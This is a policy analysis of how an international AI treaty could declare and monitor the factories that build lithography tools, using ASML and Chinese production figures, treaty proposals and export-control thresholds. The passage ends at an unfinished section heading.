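# Declaring and monitoring the factories that build lithography tools under an AI treaty

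## What lithography tools are and who builds them

A lithography tool is a machine that prints circuit patterns on a wafer, the thin disc of silicon that a factory later cuts into chips. A handful of companies build these machines in their own factories and sell them to chip factories, called fabs. Some proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence would limit AI by counting the chips it runs on, and nobody can make those chips in quantity without lithography. Such a treaty could require monitoring of the fabs that use the tools, and also of the factories that build them. Monitoring the toolmakers' factories is a less familiar idea and probably a more intrusive one.

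A fab builds a chip in layers, repeating the same cycle for each one. It deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats it with photoresist (a light-sensitive layer), prints a pattern into the photoresist with a lithography tool, develops it, and etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. The *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for these tools, says the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. The printing step determines how small the features can be, and so how many transistors fit on a chip.

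The chips that train and run large AI models need many low-power transistors, which in practice means small features. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes access to chipmaking equipment as the key variable that could let China catch up in AI. It projects that China will produce only 1–2% as many AI chips as US companies in 2026 and links the gap to export controls on this equipment.

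### How the types differ

Most lithography tools are scanners. A scanner projects the pattern from a mask (a plate that carries the master pattern) through a lens or a set of mirrors while the mask and the wafer move. The smallest feature it can print, the critical dimension or CD, follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how well the optics gather and focus that light. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process and is around 0.3 in good production.

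Immersion DUV machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). A thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35, which gives features of roughly 43 nm when k₁ is 0.3. EUV machines use extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Their apertures are lower, at 0.33 on the standard model and 0.55 on the newer "High-NA" model, but the much shorter wavelength still gives smaller features, of about 12 nm and 7 nm respectively at the same k₁.

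A fab can get below the 43 nm limit without an EUV machine by using multiple patterning, which splits one dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and exposes them one after another, slightly offset. This takes more masks and machine time, and each extra exposure adds a chance of misalignment. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) matches immersion tools to process generations from 45 nm down to 7 nm (the numbers are now more labels than measurements), and warns that below 7 nm the costs and losses become hard to sustain.

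Both immersion and EUV machines matter for AI chips. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that immersion machines still print most layers on every advanced chip, and that even the 3 nm process of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, uses EUV for only a handful of critical layers. Chinese fabs cannot buy EUV machines and make their advanced chips with immersion alone, so a treaty that listed only EUV machines would miss those fabs.

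Two other kinds of tool do not use projection. An imprint tool presses a patterned template into a soft layer on the wafer, hardens the layer with ultraviolet light and lifts the template away. It needs no large projection lens, and the light's wavelength does not limit how fine the pattern can be, but contact causes defects and wears out templates. An electron-beam tool writes the pattern directly with one or more electron beams. It can draw extremely fine lines and needs no mask, but it is slow because the beam traces the pattern piece by piece. Chipmakers have mostly used electron beams to make masks and small batches of chips, though tools with many beams narrow the gap in speed.

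### From parts to a working machine

A scanner is assembled from machines that several companies build. In a DUV scanner the light comes from a gas laser, and Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for these lasers. In an EUV source, a powerful laser strikes droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that gives off light at 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors.

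Next, one set of optics shapes the light and spreads it evenly over the mask, and another shrinks the pattern, usually by a factor of four, and focuses it on the wafer. The German company Zeiss makes these optics for ASML. The mask and wafer each sit on a fast-moving platform called a stage, and the two stages must stay synchronized to within a few nanometres. ASML's current flagship immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour and place each layer within 2.5 nanometres of the one below.

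ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. According to the logistics company DHL, their parts and modules have to arrive in time for assembly, after which ASML tests the finished machine thoroughly and partly disassembles it for shipping. A complete, working scanner therefore stands in the tool factory for a while before it leaves in many crates.

Most public shipping figures are for EUV machines. ASML sent its first High-NA machine to Intel in December 2023 in 250 crates, 13 of them large containers, according to The Star's *ASML ships first "High NA" lithography system to Intel* (2023). Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* reports that this model weighs about 330,000 pounds (150 tonnes) and that installing it takes 250 engineers about six months, before calibration. When Intel moved a standard EUV machine from Oregon to its fab in Ireland, the load filled four Boeing 747 cargo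 planes and then more than 35 trucks, and single pieces weighed up to 15 tonnes. Evertiq's *An ASML EUV system arrives at Intel's fab in Ireland* adds that Intel had spent 18 months preparing the building, where the machine occupies four levels.

Immersion scanners are much smaller, so these numbers mark the top of the range. The sequence is nearly the same, and it means a tool can leave its factory months before it prints a saleable wafer. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, often by a second or third owner.

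### Who builds them, and how many

ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners for sale, and it has close to a monopoly in immersion scanners. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, gives sales of 327 lithography systems that year. Of these, 48 were EUV and 279 were DUV (a category that includes ASML's oldest ultraviolet types), and 131 of the DUV systems were immersion machines. Sales differ somewhat from production, because 300 of the 327 systems were new and 27 were used (ASML, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, ASML sold another 67 new and 12 refurbished systems, as heise online's *Lithography systems* reported. Output will probably rise. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to add 30% to its capacity in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028, and that customers were already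 asking for more than that.

Nikon, of Japan, is the only other established maker of immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* estimates ASML's share of the immersion market at 98.7%. If that is a share of machines sold, all other makers together sell about two a year. Canon, also Japanese, sells older types of optical tool and an imprint tool, but builds neither immersion nor EUV machines.

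A few young American firms are trying other methods. Multibeam, in California, builds electron-beam tools with many small columns working side by side. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up that went public with its plans in October 2025, is developing a tool that prints with X-rays. It intends to use the tool in its own fabs, so it could build lithography tools without ever selling one.

China's output is harder to determine. On July 27, 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in a story carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has two state-owned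 shareholders, and has absorbed teams from two older lithography companies, the start-up Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). On July 30, the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported in *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines.

Then in September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026 and attributed them to Yuliangsheng. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) compares the two figures and notes that the reports identify the production efforts differently. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so the 12 machines may well include the five reported earlier, but the press reports leave this unclear. A difference of seven machines would be minor for ASML, but it is larger than the lower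 estimate of China's production for the whole year.

| Builder | Lithography tools | Output, 2025–2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | EUV, immersion DUV, older optical types | 2025: 327 sold (48 EUV, 131 immersion, 148 other); first quarter of 2026: 79 sold | ASML, Tom's Hardware, heise online |
| Nikon (Japan) | Immersion DUV, older optical types | About two immersion machines a year, inferred from ASML's market share | Tom's Hardware |
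| Canon (Japan) | Older optical types, imprint | No immersion or EUV machines | – |
| Aishengna and Yuliangsheng (China) | Immersion DUV | 2026: about 5 planned, or 12 by a later report; 2027: about 20 planned | The Straits Times, TrendForce |
| SMEE (China) | Older DUV types; immersion DUV in validation | Moving into volume production, by its own account | DIGITIMES |
| Multibeam, Substrate (United States) | Electron-beam; X-ray | Early stage | – |

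The five Chinese machines equal less than 4% of what ASML delivers in a typical year, and they are worse than ASML's. Their design resembles a scanner that ASML introduced in 2008. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is testing the Chinese machine on fairly simple chips and still relies on ASML machines for production. In July, analysts at JP Morgan Chase similarly distinguished between having a handful of tools and having tools that can reliably run thousands of wafers. Still, the Chinese machine can reportedly reach the 7 nm generation with multiple patterning, the method SMIC already uses with its ASML machines.

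How far China can increase production depends on the supply of parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the machine uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but the newspaper's sources suggested that such lenses could come from the second-hand market. Many other critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware says supplier delays have limited 2026 output to about five machines.

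DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported SMEE's claim, made in November 2026, that domestic suppliers provided more than 90% of the key components in its front-end systems (those that print the circuits themselves, as opposed to packaging tools) and that the equipment was advancing into volume production. Even if true, the claim is weak evidence of progress on immersion scanners. As of August, SMEE's most advanced shipping product was a dry scanner of the 90 nm class. A count of components also gives a projection lens no more weight than a much simpler part, although Chinese suppliers are furthest behind on the lens and the light source.

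Chinese EUV machines are further off. A prototype completed in early 2025 in a Shenzhen laboratory produces EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. One obstacle is the light source. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, against roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. A start-up called Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype in October 2026, which Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, places three to five years from mass production. So for the next few years, the Chinese machines a treaty would have to count are immersion scanners.

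### Why a treaty would want a list of them

A treaty that limits AI through chips has to know roughly how many AI chips exist and where they are. States would declare their data centres and chip stocks, and inspectors would compare those declarations with the number of chips the fabs had made. The comparison would miss chips from any fab that inspectors didn't know about. Lithography tools are easier to track than chips, which are small and number in the millions. The tools are large and few, cost up to nearly $400 million each, and stay in service for decades. A treaty could therefore set up a registry of every covered lithography tool, with its location and owner. Inspectors could use the number and speed of the tools in a fab to estimate the most wafers it could print, and then check whether its declared output was plausible. If a tool was missing from its registered location, they would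 have reason to look for an undeclared fab.

For imported tools, vendors' files already contain much of this registry. ASML knows what it sold and to whom, and its engineers help install the most complex machines. Exports of its immersion scanners from the Netherlands also need a licence, so the Dutch government holds a second record. These records are incomplete. Owners resell old machines, and IAPS describes how Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get immersion scanners. But the records give inspectors a starting point that does not depend on what the inspected state declares.

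A scanner that travels from a factory in Shanghai to a fab in the same city leaves no such trail. It crosses no border, so it needs no export licence, and no foreign engineer has to install it. The builder and the buyer have records, but both answer to the government whose compliance is in question. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. If its reported plans hold, there will be about 25 of these machines by the end of 2027. If they last as long as ASML's, nearly all will still be printing wafers in the 2050s.

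## The case for covering tool factories as well as fabs

Published proposals for AI treaties cover chips and fabs in detail but give the companies that build lithography tools a few lines at most. Two go further than the rest, one by listing inspection methods for toolmakers and the other by including draft treaty text on transferring ownership of their products.

### What the proposals ask of toolmakers

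Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether the methods that inspectors use for nuclear weapons and materials could also verify a state's count of its AI chips. In Baker's hypothetical treaty, states would report the location and serial numbers of their most advanced AI chips and of "the machines that make them". At some sites upstream of the fabs, inspectors would check accounts of chip-making machines and monitor what the sites buy. They would "perhaps" also use cameras and portal monitoring (permanent inspection of what leaves a factory through its gates), but only at highly centralized suppliers. ASML is about as centralized as a supplier can be, but Baker's list of measures does not single out lithography. Baker offers the scheme to show that reliable verification is possible, "not a policy suggestion".

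*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of chip production facilities "and key inputs to chip production", so that nobody can set up an unmonitored supply chain. The article does not say what the key inputs are, but its notes give one example, EUV machines. The article also says that monitoring of chip production starts with fabrication, which comes after toolmaking, so a tool factory is covered only if "key inputs" can be read to include it.

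The draft is stricter about moving equipment than about moving chips. A party can presume approval for selling AI chips to another party or within its own borders, but not for transferring chip-making equipment. Every equipment transfer "within or between Parties" needs the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this means Aishengna could not deliver a scanner to a fab in the same city without American consent, which China would be hard to persuade to accept. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that an AI chip is useful for a few years, while equipment can make chips for many more, and that a country might join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. The draft also lets the Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, because of the same fear of breakout.

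The draft rule has gaps. It restricts equipment for AI chips but lets parties trade equipment for other advanced chips among themselves. An immersion scanner can print both phone processors and AI chips, so what the rule covers depends on definitions that the draft leaves to an annex. The rule also applies to sales and transfers, so it may not cover a company that builds a tool for its own fab, as Substrate plans to do. And an approval procedure would not reveal a tool whose builder never applies for approval.

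*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's, and sorts their measures into categories, eleven of which concern newly made hardware. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, and three include fab inspections. Only two, the MIRI draft and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include export controls on fab equipment. None of the eleven categories is for inspecting toolmakers. In the comparison, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has fab inspections, production tracking and a chip registry, but no export controls on fab equipment.

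The count of two is probably low. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend multilateral export controls on chip production equipment, though Koopmanschap and Barten's table does not credit them with it. Scher and Thiergart call for registering key production facilities, and they think tracking EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production "for years", provided no other way of producing chips becomes viable. They worry that one might, particularly if highly capable AI systems help to find it.

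Two more catalogues of measures add little on toolmakers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on critical equipment and on materials such as silicon wafers, along with surveillance to detect new fabs and inspection or verified shutdown of existing ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors count a fab's lithography machines to put an upper bound on how many chips it can make.

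All four texts that specify a type of tool name EUV machines. That is an odd choice if the aim is to catch undeclared tools, because ASML's records already cover EUV machines but not the immersion scanners that China is starting to build.

### The argument in five premises

An argument for covering tool factories as well as fabs runs as follows.

1. A state that wants to make AI chips in secret needs lithography tools.
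2. A registry built on vendors' sales records omits tools that the state's own companies build.
3. A tool missing from the registry could equip a fab that inspectors do not know about.
4. Checks at declared fabs would not find that tool.
5. Inspectors can count tools more easily at the factory that builds them than anywhere else.

If all five claims hold, a treaty that relies on counting chips should also cover the factories that make the tools. The first two claims are fairly secure. The third is disputed, and the fourth is true only for some hiding places.

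### Lithography and the other bottlenecks

A cheating state would almost certainly need lithography tools, but they may not have to be secret. Baker points out that the state could under-report what its declared machines produce. Counting tools would not detect this, so Baker proposes putting instruments on the machines, checking the materials a fab buys, and inspecting what it ships.

A more serious objection is that lithography is only one of several bottlenecks. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, names three for China: making logic chips (the processors themselves), making memory, and packaging the two together. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, and TSMC dominates advanced packaging. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, forecast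 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would be able to make millions of chips in one year but would be constrained by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory in the next. If memory is the main constraint, inspectors might learn more by counting memory than by counting lithography tools.

Inspectors should probably count memory too, but this is a poor substitute for counting lithography tools. Memory stacks are small, and a state could stockpile or smuggle them far more easily than a scanner. Memory makers also use lithography tools, so an unaccounted-for scanner could help relieve a memory shortage. Fedasiuk and Torres consider logic fabrication the most consequential of the three bottlenecks and the hardest to replicate.

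### Tools that leave no sales record

The treaty would oblige a state to declare its home-built tools along with its imported ones, so a registry would not rest on sales records alone. This answers the second premise in part, but inspectors could check the declaration of a scanner from Shanghai only against other documents from the same state.

Records from foreign parts suppliers could fill some of the gap. If the Chinese immersion machine does depend on Zeiss lenses, the number of suitable lenses that reached China limits the number of scanners. But any such lenses probably came through the second-hand market, where records are worst. The gap is also likely to grow, because each part that moves to a Chinese supplier removes another outside record.

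Whether a few home-built tools matter depends on how much a single unmonitored scanner could do. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's existing fleet at several hundred DUV machines and estimate that Chinese buyers acquired close to 90 of the 129 immersion systems that ASML shipped in 2024. Five or even 20 domestic scanners a year would be few by comparison, but a treaty could list and monitor the imported machines.

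### What one missed scanner is worth

A rough formula gives the number of working dies a fab could get from one scanner in a year. A die is the rectangle of silicon that becomes a chip or part of one.

Dies per year = (wafers per hour × 8,760 × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield

Uptime is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the scanner is printing. Exposures per wafer is the number of times each wafer must pass through this scanner. Yield is the share of dies that work.

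A slow scanner that handles 100 wafers an hour and prints 60% of the time makes 525,600 exposures a year. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, that is enough for 13,140 finished wafers. At 60 dies per wafer and a 40% yield, those wafers provide about 315,000 working dies.

Better-sourced figures are available for some of these inputs. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, most of the immersion machines that China bought in 2024 can print between 275 and 330 wafers an hour. Their ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year equals 275 wafers an hour with no downtime. They also report that yields on SMIC's 5 nm process may be as low as 20%.

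The number of exposures per wafer is harder to settle. Fedasiuk and Torres say that a 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that an immersion tool must expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each. A wafer would need 24 to 48 exposures from the missed scanner if it printed only those layers, and roughly 92 to 116 if it printed all the others too. The illustrative figure of 40 therefore assumes that older tools handle the easier layers.

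No comparable source gives uptime or dies per wafer, so the table keeps 60% uptime and 60 dies per wafer throughout. About 60 dies fit on a 300 mm wafer if each is 26 by 33 mm, the largest size a scanner can print in one exposure. Smaller dies would raise the total.

The last column converts dies into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common unit for measuring AI computing power. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies in one chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Two dies therefore count as 0.6 of an H100, assuming memory is available and no chips are lost in packaging.

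| Case | Wafers per hour | Exposures per wafer | Yield | Working dies per year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 100 | 40 | 40% | 315,000 | 95,000 |
| Speed of an ASML machine | 275 | 40 | 40% | 867,000 | 260,000 |
| Reported 5 nm yield | 100 | 40 | 20% | 158,000 | 47,000 |
| Scanner prints every layer | 100 | 116 | 40% | 109,000 | 33,000 |
| All three changes together | 275 | 116 | 20% | 150,000 | 45,000 |
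| Most pessimistic | 100 | 116 | 20% | 54,000 | 16,000 |
| Most optimistic | 330 | 24 | 40% | 1,734,000 | 520,000 |

The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of about 32. A Chinese-made scanner is unlikely to reach the bottom row because it is worse than ASML's current machines, but its actual speed is not public.

An error of 95,000 H100-equivalents is modest for a treaty that only tries to keep the two leading countries roughly level, but enormous for one that caps the training of individual AI models. Huawei reportedly wants 1.6 million logic dies in 2026, and the illustrative scanner would supply about a fifth of them. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used), which Scher and colleagues say would take 16 H100s about two years. At the same rate, 95,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in three hours. They would take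 about four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest cap in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Real training runs are less efficient than this, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

These figures are upper limits, and a scanner cannot make chips on its own. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, said equipment of all kinds makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Besides the machines for every other step of the cycle, the fab needs very clean air and water, a steady supply of chemicals and experienced workers. If it has only one scanner, the whole line stops whenever that scanner breaks down. Even when everything works, 13,140 wafers a year is only 36 a day, which is closer to the output of a pilot line than that of a commercial fab.

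China's existing scanners produce far fewer advanced chips than they could in theory. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that the machines China bought in 2024 alone could support several million 7 nm-class wafers a year. Even at poor yields, that would mean tens of millions of dies, many times what Huawei hopes for. Most of these scanners print ordinary chips, and shortages of other things a fab needs limit the output of the rest. One more scanner is therefore most valuable to a state that already has everything else a fab needs.

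### Whether a secret fab is feasible

Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because fabs of the necessary size and complexity are infeasible to build in secret, and that this will probably remain true in the coming years. They expect it to change if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, since a smaller fab would then be enough. But even a small fab would be bigger and easier to detect than the data centre that used its chips, so they conclude that hidden data centres will defeat a treaty before hidden fabs do. Scher and colleagues similarly describe the supply chain as hard to replicate in secret.

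Both papers base this judgement largely on how concentrated the industry is: ASML for EUV machines, TSMC for advanced logic, and two or three companies for memory. This is good evidence about most countries but much weaker evidence about China, which already makes AI chips without EUV machines. Scher and colleagues concede that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain". The version of their notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits this caveat. For China, the main difficulty would be concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a data centre must be before satellites can identify it, but they offer no such estimate for fabs.

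A state could also make AI chips secretly in a fab it has declared for another purpose. China, for example, has many fabs that openly make older kinds of chip. It could declare one of them as a 28 nm plant, install scanners that can also print at 7 nm, and run a few AI wafers among the rest. The equipment alone would not reveal this. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC has been testing an immersion tool designed for 28 nm chips to make 7 nm ones. Keeping a known fab's use secret would be much easier than hiding an entire fab. Article VI of the MIRI draft could cover such a plant, since it applies to facilities "potentially producing AI chips", but inspectors would have to apply that phrase to many ordinary fabs.

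The point about hidden data centres is stronger, at least for the first years of a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. The illustrative scanner would need more than six years to supply that many. They also find that observers can mostly detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but cannot rule out deliberately hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000. A state that wanted to cheat soon after signing would do better to keep back chips it already had.

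Controls on tools matter more over the long term. Chips held back in 2027 will be outdated within a few years, and a hidden data centre will then need new ones. A scanner built in 2027 could help make those replacements for decades. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that control over new chips makes hidden data centres easier to deal with, because the search for them only has to succeed once, when the treaty begins. They add that tracking chip-making equipment would strengthen control over fabs as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. The difficulty of finding hidden data centres is therefore a reason to watch the supply of new chips, and the tools used to make them, more closely, though it also suggests dealing with existing chips first.

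### What inspections at declared fabs would catch

The fourth premise is false for fabs that inspectors already visit, because they would have a good chance of finding an unregistered scanner if a state put one there. Baker proposes inspections specifically for undeclared chip-making machines, checks of the building's layout for secret rooms, and portal monitoring for machines or large components going in. An immersion scanner is large and has a serial number, so if inspectors may walk through the entire cleanroom, comparing the machines there with the registry is one of the simpler tasks a treaty could give them.

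The case for covering tool factories holds for undeclared fabs and for ordinary fabs outside the scope of inspections. To find undeclared fabs, Baker relies on satellites, challenge inspections (visits to a suspicious site at short notice) and monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs. Monitoring those sales already means watching toolmakers, and it works only if they report their sales honestly.

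Inspectors who verify a list of declared sites may learn little about what is missing from it, and the record of nuclear inspections fits this worry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Baker records that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigation began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the agency had special powers after the Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the site in any of the four cases. The comparison is imperfect, since almost none of these states had accepted the stronger inspection rules that came later.

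Estimates from outside the country would not make up for this. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes two estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei could make in the same year. Internal US government sources said 200,000, while others projected 700,000 or more. Part of the gap comes from dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through shell companies. But the gap equals the yearly output of about three of the illustrative scanners, so estimates this uncertain would not reveal that one scanner is missing.

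### Counting at the factory or somewhere else

Counting lithography tools at the factory is appealing mainly because so few are made. Even if Aishengna reaches its target of about 20 machines in 2027, one will leave the factory roughly every two and a half weeks. Each machine has to stay there while workers assemble and test it. Once it has left, inspectors must look for it among all the buildings in the country that could hold it. Chips are even harder to count, since a fab makes thousands of them for every scanner that a tool factory ships.

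A treaty could instead cover other companies that supply fabs. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a brief on export controls from a Georgetown University think tank, presents controls on lithography alone and wider controls on chipmaking equipment as two options for slowing fab construction. Inspectors could similarly track etching and deposition machines, or materials such as photoresist and blank wafers. Materials have one clear advantage, because a fab has to keep buying them for as long as it runs. Photoresist purchases are therefore evidence of a working fab, whereas a missing scanner might be in storage.

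A small secret fab needs very little material. The 13,140 wafers in the example are what a large fab uses in a week or two, and a state could divert that many from legitimate purchases over a year without reducing them much. Etching and deposition machines are more numerous than scanners and come from more companies, so their makers would have to report on many more products to achieve the same result. Fedasiuk and Torres call lithography the most concentrated point in the supply network. Records from other suppliers would be a useful cross-check, especially while foreign companies still sell to Chinese fabs, but they would rarely be enough to show that a particular scanner existed.

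Counting tools at the factory misses any that the state assembles elsewhere. Fedasiuk and Torres discuss a similar problem with export controls, where China buys restricted components separately and assembles the machine at home. They consider this a real risk, but much harder and slower than buying a complete tool, and would extend controls to vital components in later legislation. A treaty might also have to cover lenses and light sources.

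Monitoring tool factories misses every tool that left before the inspectors arrived. This matters little for ASML's machines, because the sales records go back decades. But if monitoring begins only at the end of 2027, it could miss every Chinese immersion scanner built up to then. Inspectors would have to find those scanners in the fabs, relying mainly on the state's own declaration.

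## What counts as a lithography tool factory

A state can declare its tool factories only if the treaty defines "tool factory", and none of the proposals described above does. A definition has to specify which machines count and which of the buildings a machine passes through on its way to a fab is the factory. Export-control law defines the machines in detail but contains almost nothing on the buildings.

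### How export controls define the machines

Governments that restrict exports of lithography equipment mostly describe it by what it can do. The main entry in the US control list, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), covers every scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes all EUV machines. It covers a scanner with a wavelength of 193 nm or more only if the scanner can print features of 45 nm or less and has an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. Overlay is the error in lining up a new pattern with one already on the wafer, and for this limit it is measured between two layers printed by the same machine. A second entry covers similar scanners with slightly worse overlay.

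| Equipment | Main US entry | Second US entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, wavelength under 193 nm | All | – |
| Scanner, wavelength of 193 nm or more | Features of 45 nm or less, and overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Features of 45 nm or less, and overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |
| Imprint tool | Features of 45 nm or less, or overlay better than 1.5 nm | Overlay above 1.5 and up to 4.0 nm |
| Electron-beam tool that writes on wafers | Beam of 15 nm or less, or overlay error under 27 nm | – |
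| Upgrades for immersion scanners | Finer features, and overlay improved to 1.5 nm or less | Finer features, and overlay improved to between 1.5 and 2.4 nm; or over 1% more wafers an hour |

The Dutch rules use the same numbers for scanners. The *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), a ministerial order published in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, keeps scanners with overlay from 1.50 to 2.40 nm on the national list. Scanners with finer overlay moved to the EU's common list in November 2025.

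The lists calculate the smallest feature with a version of the Rayleigh criterion, K × λ / NA, and the choice of K affects which scanners they cover. The current US and Dutch lists set K at 0.25, which gives 36 nm for an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 and 52 nm for a dry scanner with an aperture of 0.93. The 45 nm limit therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones. The EU list in EUR-Lex (2022) had the same limit but set K at 0.35, which gives 50 nm for the same immersion scanner, so the entry did not cover it.

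Other limits have moved too. Dutch licensing already applied to ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models, and the government then extended it to the older 1970i and 1980i (ASML, 2024).

Copying these thresholds into a treaty would be risky because of the overlay condition. Nobody has published an overlay figure for the Chinese immersion scanner. If its overlay is worse than 2.40 nm, both US entries in the table would fail to cover a machine that can reportedly make 7 nm chips. Published figures are also hard to compare. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, from early 2023, gives 1.5 nm for a 2022 ASML immersion model, while Tom's Hardware gives 2.5 nm for ASML's current flagships. The two sources may be reporting different measurements, since overlay is worse when the layers come from different machines.

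In their American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres name aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion as measurable features on which regulators could base controls. Overlay is the least suitable for a treaty because inspectors would have to run test wafers to measure it, and an upgrade can change it. Wavelength and aperture depend on the laser and the lens, which are much harder to swap. A treaty could cover every immersion and EUV scanner, whatever its overlay.

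That would still leave out dry scanners. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1460K*, a dry machine that prints 57 nm features with an overlay of 3.5 nm, is well outside the thresholds. But SemiAnalysis calculates that a dry scanner of this type could produce the 40 nm line spacing of TSMC's 7 nm process if the fab split each pattern four ways. This would cost more than immersion, and doing it at scale would require many good machines. Leaving dry scanners out is probably reasonable at first, provided the treaty lets its technical body add them later.

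### Why the lists do not identify a factory

Export-control lists determine whether an item needs a licence when someone wants to export it, regardless of how many buildings it was made in. A declaration of factories also has to cover sites where no tool has been finished yet, and tools that nobody will export. For example, Substrate's planned X-ray machine would probably meet the US definition of a controlled scanner, because X-rays have a wavelength far below 193 nm, but Substrate would need no export licence to use it in its own American fabs.

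US law comes closer to identifying the factory in a rule about how buyers will use what they buy. *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence for listed items that will help to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China and certain other countries. The rule covers transfers inside those countries as well as exports, and components as well as whole machines, but it still regulates shipments. It refers to the "facility" that makes advanced chips, but for chipmaking equipment it mentions only the activity, so a supplier has to know what the buyer is doing but not which building is the factory.

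In its guidance, BIS also interprets "production" broadly, to cover equipment for any stage, including testing. It declines to list this equipment, so exporters have to judge for themselves what counts. That may be acceptable when a government can penalise an exporter who judges wrongly, but a treaty that did the same would leave the judgement to the state that inspectors are supposed to check.

### Three places to draw the line

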